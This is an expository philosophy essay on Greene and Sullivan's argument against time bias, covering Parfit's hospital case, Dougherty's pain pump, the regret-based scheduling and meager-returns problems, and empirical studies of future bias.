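# "Against Time Bias" by Preston Greene and Meghan Sullivan

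## The hospital case and the view the paper attacks

Time bias is caring more or less about a pleasure or pain because of when it happens. In *Against Time Bias* (*Ethics*, 2015), Preston Greene and Meghan Sullivan argue that philosophers who condemn one common form of time bias should not excuse another.

Derek Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the clearest example of the form of time bias that philosophers excuse. A patient wakes up in hospital with no memory of going to sleep. The surgery there is safe but very painful, and patients have to stay awake for it. Afterwards, a drug erases their memory of the last few hours. The nurse knows the facts about two patients but can't remember which of them this one is. Either this patient had a ten-hour operation yesterday, the longest ever performed, or will have a one-hour operation later today. While the nurse goes to check,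 Parfit's patient hopes to have had the ten-hour operation, even though that would mean a life with nine more hours of agony. Phillips (2021), in *Why Future-Bias Isn't Rationally Evaluable*, quotes the passage in full and remarks that many philosophers find this preference too obviously rational to need a defence.

### Two biases and three positions

Greene and Sullivan call the patient's preference future bias and discuss it alongside near bias, which makes people put off going to the dentist. On their definition (p. 948), a person who can have only one of two future pleasures is near-biased if she prefers one because it would come sooner, even though it is no greater than the other after adjusting for how likely she thinks each is. Greene repeats this definition in *Social bias, not time bias* (2024). With pains, near bias is a preference for the more distant one.

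The definition of future bias, which Phillips takes from page 949, has the same form. A person is future-biased about pleasure if she prefers one pleasure to another that is at least as great because the first is present or future and the second is past. She is future-biased about pain if she prefers one pain to another that is no worse because the first is past.

Wanting something sooner is near bias only if you want it sooner because it would then be nearer. Someone who wants the dinner tonight because the restaurant may close next month is not near-biased. Nor is a person who likes looking forward to things biased in the opposite direction, as Sullivan (2014) points out in *Featured Philosop-her*. She suggests a test: would you pay $5 to have a wonderful gift arrive in five years rather than this month? She thinks people who say they like to wait mostly enjoy the anticipation, which is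 a pleasure they have now. But uncertainty about the future cannot fully explain her own procrastination, because she delays having a bad tooth filled even though she is confident that it will only hurt more if she waits.

The third chapter of Greene's doctoral dissertation, *Rationality and Success* (2013), contains an earlier version of the argument. In the dissertation, Greene distinguishes three answers to the question of what a rational person should make of these biases.

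The economic view permits both biases, provided that a person's preferences are consistent. This condition allows exponential discounting but rules out hyperbolic discounting, which most people seem to do. If a pleasure of size V lies t years off and the yearly discount rate is D, an exponential discounter values it now at V / (1 + D)^t, and a hyperbolic discounter at V / (1 + Dt). Greene borrows an example in which a person prefers $100 now to $200 in three years, yet prefers $200 in nine years to $100 in six. The hyperbolic formula yields this pattern when D is 0.5. The $200 cheque due in three years is worth $80 to her today, less than the $100 she could have now. If both cheques are moved six years later, they are worth about $36 and $25, so she prefers the larger one. As the dates approach, she will change her mind without having learned anything new. An exponential discounter never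 does this, because a three-year delay always reduces the value by the same proportion, so the economic view does not criticise her impatience.

Most philosophers who have written on the subject object to near bias but accept future bias. Henry Sidgwick held in the nineteenth century that we have no reason to care more about one moment of experience than another just because it comes earlier or later. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), asked for "an impartial concern for all parts of our life". Both allowed that a distant good may count for less if it is less certain. Greene lists the logician Arthur Prior among those who assume that future bias is permissible, and some later writers read Prior as making it a requirement. Christopher Heathwood went beyond permission, writing in 2008 that it is perfectly fitting to stop caring about a past pain altogether, since "it's over and done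 with". Greene's dissertation calls this split treatment of the two biases the philosophical view. Greene, Holcombe and colleagues (2021), in *The Rationality of Near Bias toward both Future and Past Events*, call it the traditional hybrid view, which is the better name because the split is what is odd about it.

The remaining position is complete temporal neutrality, which holds that when a pleasure or pain occurs is not in itself a reason to care more or less about it. A temporally neutral patient in Parfit's hospital hopes to be the one with an hour of pain still to come.

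### Why waiting pays and generosity may not

The usual case against near bias has two steps. The first is that the bias is arbitrary, because a pleasure does not get better by being closer in time. The second is that someone who keeps taking small pleasures now in place of larger ones later ends up with less pleasure over her life. Sullivan gives this case and thinks it is pretty good. Greene thinks it needs a third step, because of a challenge from Thomas Nagel.

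Nagel argued in 1970 that favouring oneself over other people is arbitrary in the same way as favouring today over next year. Few critics of near bias want to accept this. They think it foolish to neglect one's old age, but not equally foolish to care more about one's own toothache than about a stranger's. They cannot distinguish the two cases by pointing to lost pleasure, because a person who keeps a small pleasure for herself instead of giving a stranger a large one also leaves less pleasure in the world than she could have.

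Greene's answer uses an idea that David Brink calls compensation. In Walter Mischel's experiment, a child could eat one marshmallow at once or wait a few minutes and have two. The child who waits later gets back more than she gave up, but a child who gives up a marshmallow so that somebody else can have two may never get anything back. Greene compares the first sacrifice to an investment and the second to a pure loss. This difference lets a philosopher reject near bias without also rejecting self-interest.

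It does depend on the same person making the sacrifice and collecting the reward. Parfit suggested that what matters in survival comes in degrees, so a person has weaker ties to the self who will exist decades from now. Sullivan gives the example of $100 that she could spend on dinner tomorrow or put into a retirement account and use to buy a jet ski in thirty-four years. If the old woman on the jet ski is only partly Sullivan, then Sullivan gets only part of the benefit. She concedes that near bias would make sense if Parfit were right, but she thinks a future person either is her or is not.

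Another reply does not rely on a claim about personal identity. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, imagines a man who must have a painful operation and must also take a pill that will change his personality and block his memories for a day. The operation takes one hour if he has it before taking the pill and two if he has it while the pill is working. Podgorski thinks the man should clearly choose the one-hour operation, however weak his psychological ties to the person he will be under the pill. That seems right, and it suggests that weak psychological ties do little to justify discounting pain.

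The appeal to compensation changes what defenders of the hybrid view have to show. Greene is willing to grant Heathwood that the line between past and future looks less arbitrary than a line between next week and next year. But if near bias is irrational because of the harm it does to the person who has it, philosophers should also ask what harm future bias does.

### A patient who takes two pills

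For a long time, future bias seemed to have no effect on people's choices. A near-biased person can give up a large pleasure next year for a small one today, and people often do, but nobody can trade pleasures between the past and the future. Dan Moller made this point in 2002, in a passage that Podgorski quotes, saying that future bias affects what people hope and feel but cannot lead them to choose the worse of two options. Parfit's patient can be relieved or disappointed when the nurse returns, but has no decision to make.

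The bias makes people change their minds. Two days earlier, when both operations lie ahead, the patient would plainly prefer the one-hour operation. Once the date of the longer one has passed, the preference reverses. Dougherty (2011), in *On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass*, suspects that this reversal had bothered nobody because it seemed to make no difference to how people act, and then describes a hospital in which it does.

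The patient arrives on Monday and is equally likely to receive either of two courses of surgery. The early course means four painful hours on Tuesday and one on Thursday. The late course means three painful hours, all on Thursday. Any operation leaves the patient with several days of amnesia, but a bedside calendar always shows the date. Dougherty also supposes that the patient is averse to risk, in the sense that she will always give up at least a little to bring the good and bad outcomes of a fifty-fifty gamble closer together.

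On Monday the patient faces five hours of pain in total if she is on the early course and three if she is on the late one. The hospital offers her a pill that would take 29 minutes off Thursday's pain on the early course and add 31 minutes to it on the late course, making the totals four hours 31 minutes and three hours 31 minutes. She takes the pill, which narrows the gap between the totals from two hours to one but raises her expected pain by one minute.

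On Wednesday she does not know whether she had surgery the day before. Suppose she is future-biased and so counts only Thursday. The early course leaves her 31 minutes to get through and the late course three hours 31 minutes, so she now hopes for the early course, which she dreaded on Monday. A second pill would add 30 minutes in the early case and remove 30 in the late case, narrowing the gap between her two possible Thursdays from three hours to two. This insures her against the worse Thursday without changing the average, so she takes the second pill too.

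| | Early course | Late course |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's pill, effect on Thursday's pain | −29 minutes | +31 minutes |
| Wednesday's pill, effect on Thursday's pain | +30 minutes | −30 minutes |
| Both pills | +1 minute | +1 minute |

Whichever course she is on, she suffers an extra minute and gets nothing for it. Dougherty calls such a person a pain pump, by analogy with the "money pump", a person whose circular preferences lead her to pay for a series of swaps that ends where it began. The result depends on future bias. A temporally neutral patient with the same dislike of risk would turn down the second pill, because she would still count Tuesday's four hours, and the pill would widen the gap between the two totals from one hour to two.

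Dougherty argues that foreseeing the outcome would not lead the patient to refuse the pills, because she never gets to choose between both pills and neither. By her own preferences, she does better on Monday to take the first pill, whatever she will do on Wednesday, and better on Wednesday to take the second, whatever she did on Monday. Her Monday and Wednesday selves are like the suspects in a prisoner's dilemma, each of whom does better by confessing although both would gain if neither did. She would avoid the problem if she could bind herself on Monday, but so would someone with circular preferences, whom most theorists are willing to call irrational.

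Dougherty does not claim to have refuted future bias. Pain pumps might be rational. If they are not, strong risk aversion might be irrational, or future bias might be, or only the combination of the two. Dougherty sees "no decisive grounds" for choosing among these possibilities.

Greene and Sullivan agree that future bias is at fault but do not think this case can show it. Their objection, which appears in Greene's dissertation and which Podgorski reports from the published paper, concerns the patient's attitude to risk. Standard decision theory explains caution about money by its diminishing value. A second $10 is worth less to most people than the first, so they prefer a certain $10 to an even chance of $20 or nothing. But two hours of pain, measured as the patient feels it, are twice as bad as one. A patient who gives something up to narrow the gap between a long and a short operation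 must therefore dislike risk in pain for its own sake, which the standard theory does not allow. The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory that allows it, but a defender of future bias can decline to adopt that theory.

Podgorski is not persuaded, and has a point. Many economists treat "utility" as just the numbers that predict a person's choices. On that reading, a person's utility curve may bend only because she is cautious, not because she thinks the second hour of pain is worse than the first. Understood this way, the standard theory can accommodate Dougherty's patient.

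An experiment reported in *Can We Turn People Into Pain Pumps?* offers some evidence that such patients exist. Researchers gave a version of the case to 100 philosophy undergraduates and kept the 75 who answered every comprehension question correctly. Of these, 37 took the first pill, accepting an extra minute of expected pain to narrow the gap, and 19, about a quarter, took both. The researchers read the second pill as a test of future bias. That seems too quick, because the pill appeals to people who are both future-biased and cautious, and a future-biased student with no fear of risk had no particular reason to take it. Still, about half the students accepted more expected pain to reduce a risk, which makes the attitude hard to dismiss as a philosopher's invention.

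The objection does establish that a defender of future bias can blame the problem in Dougherty's case on the other principle it relies on. Greene and Sullivan wanted to pair future bias with a principle that would be harder to give up, and they chose one about avoiding regret.

Even with that principle in place, their conclusion is conditional. They write in the abstract that "those who reject near bias should instead endorse complete temporal neutrality", and so should reject future bias too. An economist who permits both biases can agree that they make people worse off and still permit them. So can a follower of David Hume who thinks that reason has no authority over basic preferences. And a philosopher who is certain that Parfit's patient is rational could conclude that near bias is acceptable too, and stop objecting to it.

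## A restaurant dinner and a choice of cookies: the argument from regret

The principle about regret goes back to Michael Bratman's work on temptation. Bratman's Ann likes beer with dinner and a book afterwards, but she can't concentrate on the book after more than one beer. Before dinner she wants one beer and the book. After the first beer she prefers a second, and later in the evening she prefers the book again. If being rational meant doing whatever you most want at the moment, a rational Ann would drink the second beer every night and never read. Bratman thinks she can do better by considering "how one will see matters at the conclusion of one's plan" and avoiding choices she expects to regret. Regret here means preferring that one had chosen otherwise, whether or not this feels painful.

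Greene took up the idea in 2013 but limited it to people who know exactly what their options will lead to and what they will later prefer. Without that limit, following the principle leads to bad choices. Suppose ten miners are trapped in one of two flooding shafts, and rescuers who don't know which one have enough sandbags to block only one shaft. All ten miners die if the rescuers block the wrong shaft, but only one dies if they block neither. They should block neither, even though once they learn where the miners were, they will wish they had blocked that shaft.

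In Greene's 2013 dissertation, it is irrational to choose an option you are certain to regret when you could have one you are certain never to regret. Under the weaker published principle, Weak No Regrets (p. 958), a fully informed person may rationally choose the option she will never regret, but she does not have to. One of Greene's own cases shows why the change helps. Jane is about to develop a disease that will leave her indifferent to every decision. One medicine rarely prevents it. Another always does, but it will make her somewhat reckless, and she will regret some of what she does afterwards. The more effective medicine may well be the better choice anyway. Greene had to make an exception for cases like this in the dissertation. The published principle has less need of one, because it leaves Jane free to take either medicine.

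Bnefsi, in *Future Bias and Regret*, sets out Greene and Sullivan's argument in four steps, which come to this:

1. A fully informed person may rationally avoid certain regret.
2. A future-biased person who avoids certain regret will put off pleasures for no good reason, and will sometimes take a smaller later pleasure over a larger earlier one.
3. It is irrational to plan in these ways.
4. So future bias is irrational.

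The weaker principle makes the first step harder to deny, but it implies that a future-biased person *may* make these plans, not that she must. Greene and Sullivan think even this is a problem, because if future bias and the avoidance of regret were both rational, the resulting plans would be rational too.

*Can We Turn People Into Pain Pumps?* disputes this inference. A person can reasonably prefer kangaroo mince to watermelon, or watermelon to chocolate cake, or chocolate cake to kangaroo mince, but can't rationally have all three preferences at once. Future bias and an aversion to regret may also be harmless separately and bad together. Greene thinks we should give up whichever of the two has the weaker justification, which depends largely on how bad the plans are and how secure the principle is.

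### Jack books a table

On Monday morning Jack wins a free meal at a fancy French restaurant, which he can eat on any night in the coming week. Every night suits him equally well, and the meal would be equally good and equally likely to happen on any of them. He books Monday and has a delicious dinner. On Tuesday he would rather have the dinner still ahead of him, and he regrets his choice because he could have booked any of the six remaining nights (p. 959).

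Booking Tuesday would only have delayed the regret until Wednesday, when five nights would remain. Even after a Saturday dinner, he would wake up wishing he had booked Sunday. No later night follows Sunday, so it is the one night he can be sure of never regretting. By Weak No Regrets, he may therefore wait for Sunday, although it is no better than the other nights. Greene and Sullivan call this the scheduling problem.

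Greene reaches the same result from another principle, that a rational person prefers a plan that satisfies all her present and future preferences to one that satisfies only some. Only the Sunday booking satisfies all of Jack's. It would not satisfy all the preferences of someone who was also near-biased, because he would wish on Monday that he had booked an earlier night. The scheduling problem is therefore specific to the hybrid view.

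In *Future-Bias*, Dorsey (2017) defends future bias against Greene and Sullivan and doubts that Jack's plan is irrational. Kauppinen, in *Agency, Experience, and Future Bias*, finds the example fairly convincing but concedes that Dorsey has shown our intuitions about such cases to be less firm than they look. Podgorski points out that if every night is equally good, a man who dislikes regret loses nothing by waiting for Sunday. It would be odd to call waiting a serious failing in that case.

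Suppose there is no deadline, and the restaurant asks Jack each day whether he would like to book for the next day. He knows he will regret any dinner he books, so he declines each time, and if he lives forever he may never eat. It is less clear that Weak No Regrets supports this version. Jack is fully informed, so he can foresee that he will keep declining, and on any given day he would rather have a dinner ahead of him than no dinner at all. He will also regret never eating, so he has no regret-free option and can't appeal to the principle to justify waiting.

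### Billy and the cookies

Billy can have two cookies now or one later (p. 961), so waiting involves a real loss. Suppose his future bias is absolute, so that past pleasures count for nothing. Beforehand, he prefers two cookies to one. Once he has eaten the two, they have no value for him, and he wishes he had a single cookie to look forward to. After the time for the single cookie has passed, he no longer cares which he chose. Greene and Sullivan argue that if he waits for the one cookie, he will never regret it, so he may rationally choose it. The size of the sacrifice makes no difference. Greene's dissertation illustrates this meager returns problem by having Billy give up ten cookies now for a morsel later.

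Podgorski objects that Billy would immediately regret choosing the smaller portion, because both pleasures are still ahead of him when he chooses and he has picked the worse one. Greene and Sullivan seem to count only the regrets he has after the time for the larger pleasure is over. Offering the two cookies right away shortens the period of early regret but does not remove it, because cookies take a minute or two to eat, and during that time Billy would rather be eating them. Avoiding the objection requires a larger pleasure so brief that he would have it at the moment he chooses it.

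Bnefsi argues that Billy will have a different regret. When he eats his one cookie, he will wish he had put it off a little longer, as Jack does with his dinner. Both options then involve regret, and Bnefsi thinks a rational person should choose the less regrettable one, which is the two cookies. But this regret depends on Billy being free to choose when he eats the later cookie. If the offer is two cookies now or one at noon on Friday, he has no later time to wish for, so he won't have this regret.

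### Giving the past some weight

Few people may be as extreme as Billy. According to *Memory, Anticipation, and Future Bias*, Lee, Shardlow and colleagues (2020) found that most of the adults and children they tested were future-biased when the past and future pleasures or pains were equal. When the researchers raised the number of past pleasures or pains from one to two, most of the children and about half the adults switched to preferring more pleasure and less pain overall.

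Greene argues in the dissertation that a milder bias still leads to regret. If past pleasures count half, Billy will not regret taking three cookies now instead of one later, because the three are still worth 1.5 to him. But he will regret taking three now instead of two later. Whatever fraction we choose, some pair of options will produce the same regret.

That is true, but it leaves out what happens after the time for the later cookies has passed.

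| | Absolute bias: two cookies now or one later | Past counts half: three cookies now or two later |
|---|---|---|
| Before either time | 2 against 1 | 3 against 2 |
| Between the two times | 0 against 1 | 1.5 against 2 |
| After both times | 0 against 0 | 1.5 against 1 |

In the last row, the Billy who gives the past half weight wishes he had taken the three cookies. If he waited for the two, he will regret it from then on. He has no option without regret, so Weak No Regrets does not apply.

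A very small weight has the same effect. Suppose past experiences count for a twentieth. Once both times have passed, two cookies are worth 0.1 and one is worth 0.05, so Billy regrets it if he waited for the single cookie. Parfit's hospital patient counts ten past hours of agony as half an hour, and still hopes to have had the long operation. A defender of future bias can therefore keep the verdict about the hospital and avoid the meager returns problem. Greene and Sullivan could reply that such a slight regret should not matter next to the stronger one Billy avoids. But they would then need a principle for weighing regrets, which would be harder to defend than Weak No Regrets.

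A fixed weight doesn't help Jack. Once the week is over, all seven dinners count equally, and Sunday is still the only night he never regrets.

Greene also considers a bias that grows as an experience recedes into the past. Suppose a past pleasure loses a tenth of its remaining weight each day, and Billy's later cookie is due in a week. The two cookies would still be worth 1.8 to him the day after he ate them, and would stay above 1 for six days. If he waits for the single cookie, he will spend those days wishing he had taken the two. Billy again has no option without regret, so the argument from regret does not apply to him.

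Jack does not. If his dinner is worth 100 to him, then on Tuesday a Monday dinner counts for 90 and a Sunday dinner still counts for 100. Thirty days after the Monday dinner, they count for about 4 and 8. Sunday's dinner always counts for more because it is later, so he never quite stops wishing he had chosen it.

This matters for Bnefsi's reply to the scheduling problem. Bnefsi argues that Jack's regret is only temporary, because once Sunday has passed he has no future dinner to compare with the one he had. Bnefsi holds that rational people may avoid permanent regret but not always temporary regret. But Jack's regret is temporary only if he gives every past dinner the same weight, or none, rather than giving past pleasures less weight as they recede.

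Even in the first case, Bnefsi has to make the surprisingly strong claim that it would be irrational for Jack to spare himself six days of regret when he would lose nothing by doing so. Bnefsi compares him to a diner who orders an unfamiliar dish, envies what other people are eating, and then comes to enjoy the new flavours. But the diner learns something about the dish, whereas Jack knew everything from the start. Bnefsi is more persuasive about the word "regret", which suggests that something went wrong. If we say instead that Jack will "change his mind" on Tuesday, it is less obvious that he has any reason to plan around it.

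Greene objects that a gradually fading bias gives strange results in the hospital case. Suppose yesterday's operation was twice as painful as the one to come, and the patient gives past pain half as much weight after five hours. Four hours after the earlier operation, she should hope that hers is still to come, but two hours later she should hope that it is over. She would have to ask the nurse exactly when the earlier operation took place before she knew what to hope for, and Parfit's case persuades people partly because nobody thinks to ask that.

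### Standing by a choice

Jack and Billy make choices, but Parfit's patient doesn't. Kauppinen thinks this is why their future bias is irrational and the patient's is not. On his view, if you act because you value something at a certain amount, you have to keep valuing it at that amount unless you learn something new about it. If Jack books Monday because the dinner is worth 10 to him, it must still be worth 10 to him on Tuesday. A later dinner would be worth no more, so he has nothing to regret. You may change a valuation as time passes if you have not acted on it and never will.

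Kauppinen tests this on a patient who chooses a two-hour operation on Thursday over a four-hour one on Tuesday, then wakes up on Wednesday unsure what has happened. He thinks that in her place he might feel a twinge of disappointment but would not wish he had chosen differently. He thinks relief would be perfectly rational if a nurse then explained that the surgeons had already operated because of a clerical error.

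One critic objected that this makes the patient's attitude depend too much on who made the decision. If her mother chose Thursday, she may wish her mother had chosen Tuesday, but she must give up that wish if she learns that she made the choice herself. Kauppinen does not find this strange, since a soldier who complains about the work can also expect to be reminded that he chose to enlist.

On Kauppinen's view, Greene and Sullivan are right about almost everything their examples support, since all of those examples involve choices. But the view doesn't support complete temporal neutrality, and defenders of future bias can still appeal to the hospital case, which was the main reason to accept their position.

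### A lawn, a riverbank and a fixed price

Dougherty (2015), in *Future-Bias and Practical Reason*, raises a problem for future bias without using Weak No Regrets. His character Victoria counts five hours of past pleasure or pain as equal to one future hour. On Friday she is deciding whether to spend a free hour on Saturday sunbathing or mowing the lawn. She values an orderly lawn at 15, an hour of mowing at −10, and an hour of sunbathing at 10. Mowing has a net value of 5 and sunbathing 10, so she sunbathes.

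When the hour is over, Victoria gives its pleasures and pains a fifth of their original value, but a tidy lawn would have kept its full value. Mowing would now be worth 13 and sunbathing is worth 2, so she wishes she had mowed the lawn, although the sunbathing was exactly as pleasant as she expected. Dougherty objects to this regret itself, not to anything she does to avoid it.

In another of his examples, the bias changes what Victoria does. She decides that five unpleasant hours clearing rubbish from a riverbank would be her fair share. Once she has done them, she counts them as one hour and concludes that she owes four more. If she keeps reasoning like this, the shifts after that last 3.2 and 2.56 hours, and her total approaches 25 hours.

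Dougherty thinks Victoria needs a fixed exchange rate between pleasures or pains and other goods. Money she spends today won't be available next year, so she should settle on a price that she will still accept later. Dougherty argues that she could not fix her prices and remain future-biased only when comparing one pleasure with another. Suppose a minute of good food is worth exactly $1 to her whether it is past or future. Then she is indifferent between having had the minute and keeping the dollar, and between keeping the dollar and having the minute in the future. If her preferences are consistent, she must be indifferent between the past minute and the future one, so she is not future-biased.

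This argument applies more widely than the one about Billy's cookies, because any discount on the past, however small, shifts the prices. It assumes that rationality requires some consistency in what a person values over time, which philosophers such as Brian Hedden deny. Dougherty also admits that some readers find Victoria odd but not irrational. Kauppinen can accept the verdicts about Victoria, since she acts on her valuations, and still allow Parfit's patient to be relieved.

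### Sullivan's second version

Sullivan returned to regret in her 2018 book *Time Biases*, with a principle she calls Weak Forecasting (p. 95). Under this principle, someone who has all the relevant information, and always will, may prefer an option she is sure never to regret over one she will eventually regret. Campbell (2019), in a review also titled *Time Biases*, explains that Sullivan uses the principle only against absolute future bias. This narrower use is sensible, since giving the past even a little weight is enough to rescue Billy. In Campbell's example, a person chooses between 10 units of pleasure now and 1 later. The 10 units would come at the moment of choosing, so a person who chose the smaller pleasure would have no time to regret it before the larger one was past.

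Sullivan argues against future bias in general on the ground that the difference between past and future is arbitrary and so gives no reason for a preference. Campbell thinks this conflicts with another of Sullivan's principles, that a rational person wants her life *going forward* to go as well as possible. By that principle, Parfit's patient should hope that the ten hours of pain are in the past, which is the preference Sullivan rejects. Campbell suggests replacing "going forward" with "as a whole", but recognises that the original wording may have helped Sullivan avoid begging the question against future-biased readers.

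Timmerman (2020), in *Review of Time Biases*, agrees that it is irrational to choose the smaller pleasure but suspects that the fault lies with Weak Forecasting. Suppose one option brings 11 units of good and 1 unit of pain, with a brief regret while the pain lasts, and another brings 5 units of good and no regret. Weak Forecasting permits choosing the second, a choice Timmerman thinks is clearly irrational. Sullivan could add that people must always prefer the greater future good, but that requirement would be enough on its own, making Weak Forecasting superfluous.

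Podgorski makes a similar objection with a case from Richard Pettigrew. One menu serves lemon sorbet, with a pill that makes you love sorbet but love chocolate ice cream even more. The other serves the ice cream, with a pill that makes you hate sorbet and hate ice cream slightly less. Only the second menu avoids regret, because it serves the dessert you would prefer after taking the pill, but you would hate that dessert.

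Podgorski suggests repairing the principle so that it allows people to avoid only the regrets they are committed to endorsing. It would then not apply to the desserts in Pettigrew's case, where the regret would come from tastes you don't have now and need not endorse. It would still apply to Jack, because a future-biased person's later regrets come from the same attitude to the past that she has today, so she cannot dismiss them so easily. But Podgorski has not found a satisfactory account of what endorsing a regret involves. Endorsing a regret can't simply mean wanting to have it, since a future-biased person need not want to be future-biased tomorrow.

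## A prisoner and a distant friend: why future bias feels right

Someone could agree that Jack has no good reason to save his dinner for Sunday and still doubt that almost everyone who imagines Parfit's hospital is making a mistake. Greene and Sullivan accept that anyone who calls such a common preference irrational has to explain why it is so common. Critics of near bias have to do the same, and Greene and Sullivan think those critics' best explanation also works for future bias.

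Distant pleasures and pains are usually less certain than near ones, but probabilities are hard to work out. An animal that cares less about distant things will often choose well without calculating anything, for example by taking a small meal now over a bigger one that may never come. Near bias may be a rule of thumb of this kind. It goes wrong when someone knows that two pleasures are equally certain and still prefers the nearer one.

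Greene and Sullivan give future bias a similar origin (pp. 967–969), based on control instead of probability. Dreading a pain helps an animal avoid it, and looking forward to a pleasure helps it get the pleasure. Equally strong feelings about yesterday would be wasted, because the animal can't change it. Greene traces the idea to David Hume, who wrote that the past never moves the will because no action can change it. In *Future bias in action*, Latham, Miller and colleagues (2021) think this is probably a misreading, since Hume went on to say that the effect on our passions still needed explaining.

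Parfit thought the main obstacle to rejecting future bias was having to call the hospital patient's relief irrational. Greene and Sullivan reply with a dental example in which you choose moderately painful surgery tomorrow over slightly worse surgery in a year. Just before the drilling starts, the dentist finds a complication and postpones the surgery for a year. You feel relieved, but you still think you were right to book the earlier date. So relief does not prove that a preference is rational.

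The comparison is limited because the dentist's patient still prefers the earlier surgery on reflection, whereas most people who think hard about Parfit's hospital still hope that the ten hours of surgery are in the past. So Greene and Sullivan have to explain away a considered preference as well as a feeling.

### Ben's bargain

In his 2013 dissertation, Greene tests the control explanation on an imaginary prisoner called Ben, whose guards torment him every day. On the second day, God offers to change the past so that Ben did not suffer the day before, in exchange for slightly more suffering later that day. God repeats the offer every day, and Ben always refuses because he is future-biased.

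Some numbers show what this costs him. Suppose each day's torment comes to 100 units of pain, the bargain costs 5, and the sentence lasts ten days. Ben suffers 1,000 units by refusing. If he accepted every time, each day's pain would vanish the day after, leaving only the 105 units of the last day. (Greene writes that a temporally neutral prisoner would not suffer at all, which overlooks that last day.)

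Yesterday's torment is as much in the past as the operation in Parfit's hospital. The only difference is that Ben can do something about the torment. If we cared about time itself, his refusal should seem as sensible as the patient's relief. Greene and Sullivan doubt that it does, and suggest that our intuitions about past and future are really intuitions about control.

With these numbers, though, Ben refuses only if he gives past pain less than a twentieth of the weight of future pain. A prisoner who counted it at half would gladly accept 5 to erase what he counts as 50. The case therefore works best against people who ignore past pain almost entirely, and it doesn't persuade some of them. Dorsey predicted in 2018 that even with a time machine or a "hotline to God", few people would accept a shorter operation today to erase yesterday's ten-hour one. In *What Justifies Our Bias Toward the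 Future?* (2022), Karhu says he would readily give himself seven hours of pain yesterday to avoid one hour still to come.

### One more electric shock

*Future bias in action* put a similar choice to 1,462 people recruited online in the United States. The researchers excluded almost half of them, mostly for failing a comprehension question, and analysed the answers of the remaining 743.

In the story, aliens called the Predictors have given you so many electric shocks that you have lost count. Before letting you go, they offer you one more. One of them will then travel back a week and report your answer. You will already have had 10,000 shocks if you accept the extra one, and 10,100 if you refuse. Other participants made no choice and only compared the two histories. The researchers asked some people what they would choose or hope for, and others which option was better. The table shows the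 share who favoured avoiding the one future shock even though this meant a hundred more in the past.

| | What they would choose or hope for | What they thought better |
|---|---|---|
| No control over the past | 69% | 66% |
| Control over the past | 60% | 40% |

Some participants saw a version in which refusing meant only one more past shock, so the total was the same either way. Across both versions, average future bias fell from 5.07 without control to 4.25 with it, on a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral. Control matters, as Greene supposed, but 60% of people still said they would do roughly what Ben does.

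Some of them may not have been future-biased. A person who can't quite believe in time travel will assume that the past shocks have already happened and that refusing only spares her a shock. The gap between 60% and 40% also fits Greene's view, because it suggests that some people see the case for neutrality and expect to act against it anyway. The top row fits his view less well. When people had no control, two-thirds judged it *better* to have had the hundred extra shocks, so they seem to endorse their future bias, whereas the relieved patient at the dentist does not endorse postponing.

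### The friend abroad

The other case appears in both the dissertation and the published paper. Greene, Latham and colleagues (2021) quote it from page 968 of the paper in *On Preferring that Overall, Things are Worse*. A friend from graduate school lives on the other side of the world and needs painful surgery. Either he had it yesterday and it took ten hours, or he will have it tomorrow and it will take about one. Greene and Sullivan find it easy to imagine hoping that he did not have the longer operation, even though it would now be over.

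Parfit had described a similar case. An exile hears that his dying mother faces months of agony, and a day later learns that she has already been through it and is dead. Parfit did not think the exile would be relieved to learn this.

Greene and Sullivan think emotional distance explains the difference. You don't dread your friend's operation as you would your own, so you can judge more calmly, and your calm judgment is neutral about time. Greene compares this to Adam Smith's impartial spectator, who gives a man's present and future almost equal weight because the spectator doesn't feel the man's appetites. Control can't explain the difference directly, because Parfit's patient can't affect his own surgery any more than you can affect your friend's. The explanation has to be that evolution gave us strong feelings about our own future in general, including the parts we can't change.

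For some years the evidence seemed to support Greene and Sullivan. In 2008 the psychologists Eugene Caruso, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson asked people to set fair pay for a boring data-entry job. Some imagined doing it in a month and others imagined having done it a month ago. Greene's dissertation reports that people wanted 60% more for their own future work than for their past work, but recommended the same pay for someone else whether the work was past or future.

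Greene's later research suggests otherwise. *Bias Towards the Future* (Greene, Latham and colleagues, 2022) reviews a study by Greene, Latham, Kristie Miller and James Norton in which the past and future events were equally good or bad. Most participants wanted another person's favourite meal to be in his future and his least favourite in his past, though this bias was weaker than the one they showed for themselves.

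The same four researchers then tried Parfit's ratio of ten to one. They recruited 522 people and analysed the answers of 302. Each participant read about an astronaut halfway through a ten-year voyage, who wakes up unsure which of two meal schedules the ship is following. Either the astronaut has already had ten special meals, or a single one will arrive tomorrow. The meal was either the astronaut's favourite or the one they most disliked, and the astronaut was either the participant or a man named Freddie. The researchers expected people to be future-biased for themselves and neutral for Freddie.

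| Ten past meals or one future meal | Future-biased | Opposite preference | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disliked meals, yourself | 62.5% | 18.2% | 19.3% |
| Disliked meals, Freddie | 77.1% | 12.9% | 10.0% |
| Favourite meals, yourself | 12.9% | 65.7% | 21.4% |
| Favourite meals, Freddie | 16.2% | 64.9% | 18.9% |

Greene and colleagues found no significant difference between people's preferences for themselves and for Freddie. More than three-quarters would rather Freddie had already had ten disliked meals than have one still to come, the opposite of what Greene and Sullivan expected us to feel about the friend. Greene and colleagues accept that the result undermines a popular argument for temporal neutrality. It removes one support for the 2015 paper's case but does not affect the argument from regret.

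A disliked meal is far milder than ten hours of surgery, and participants may have imagined what Freddie would want instead of asking what would be best for him. The person in the pay study was an anonymous stranger, whose wishes may have been harder to imagine. But Greene and Sullivan chose a friend, whose wishes should be even easier to imagine than Freddie's.

Karhu offers a case that may do better. Amy had five hours of painful surgery yesterday, and Betty will have four hours of it later today. Both will have five more hours tomorrow, and there is enough of a drug to spare one of them an hour of pain. Karhu expects almost everyone to give it to Amy, because her total is ten hours and Betty's is nine. If only future pain counted, Betty would be much worse off, with nine hours to come compared with Amy's five.

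The astronaut study did find a large difference between good and bad meals. A follow-up found that most people would take one future pleasure over two past ones, so most people seem to start preferring the past pleasures at a ratio somewhere between two to one and ten to one. These results suggest a stronger bias than the study by Lee and colleagues, in which about half the adults gave up their future bias when the past held more pleasure or pain than the future. *Bias Towards the Future* suggests two reasons for the difference. Lee's team asked which of two people participants would rather *be*, which may encourage them to look at each life from outside. The team also didn't specify whether those people could remember their past, and a memory can itself be pleasant or painful.

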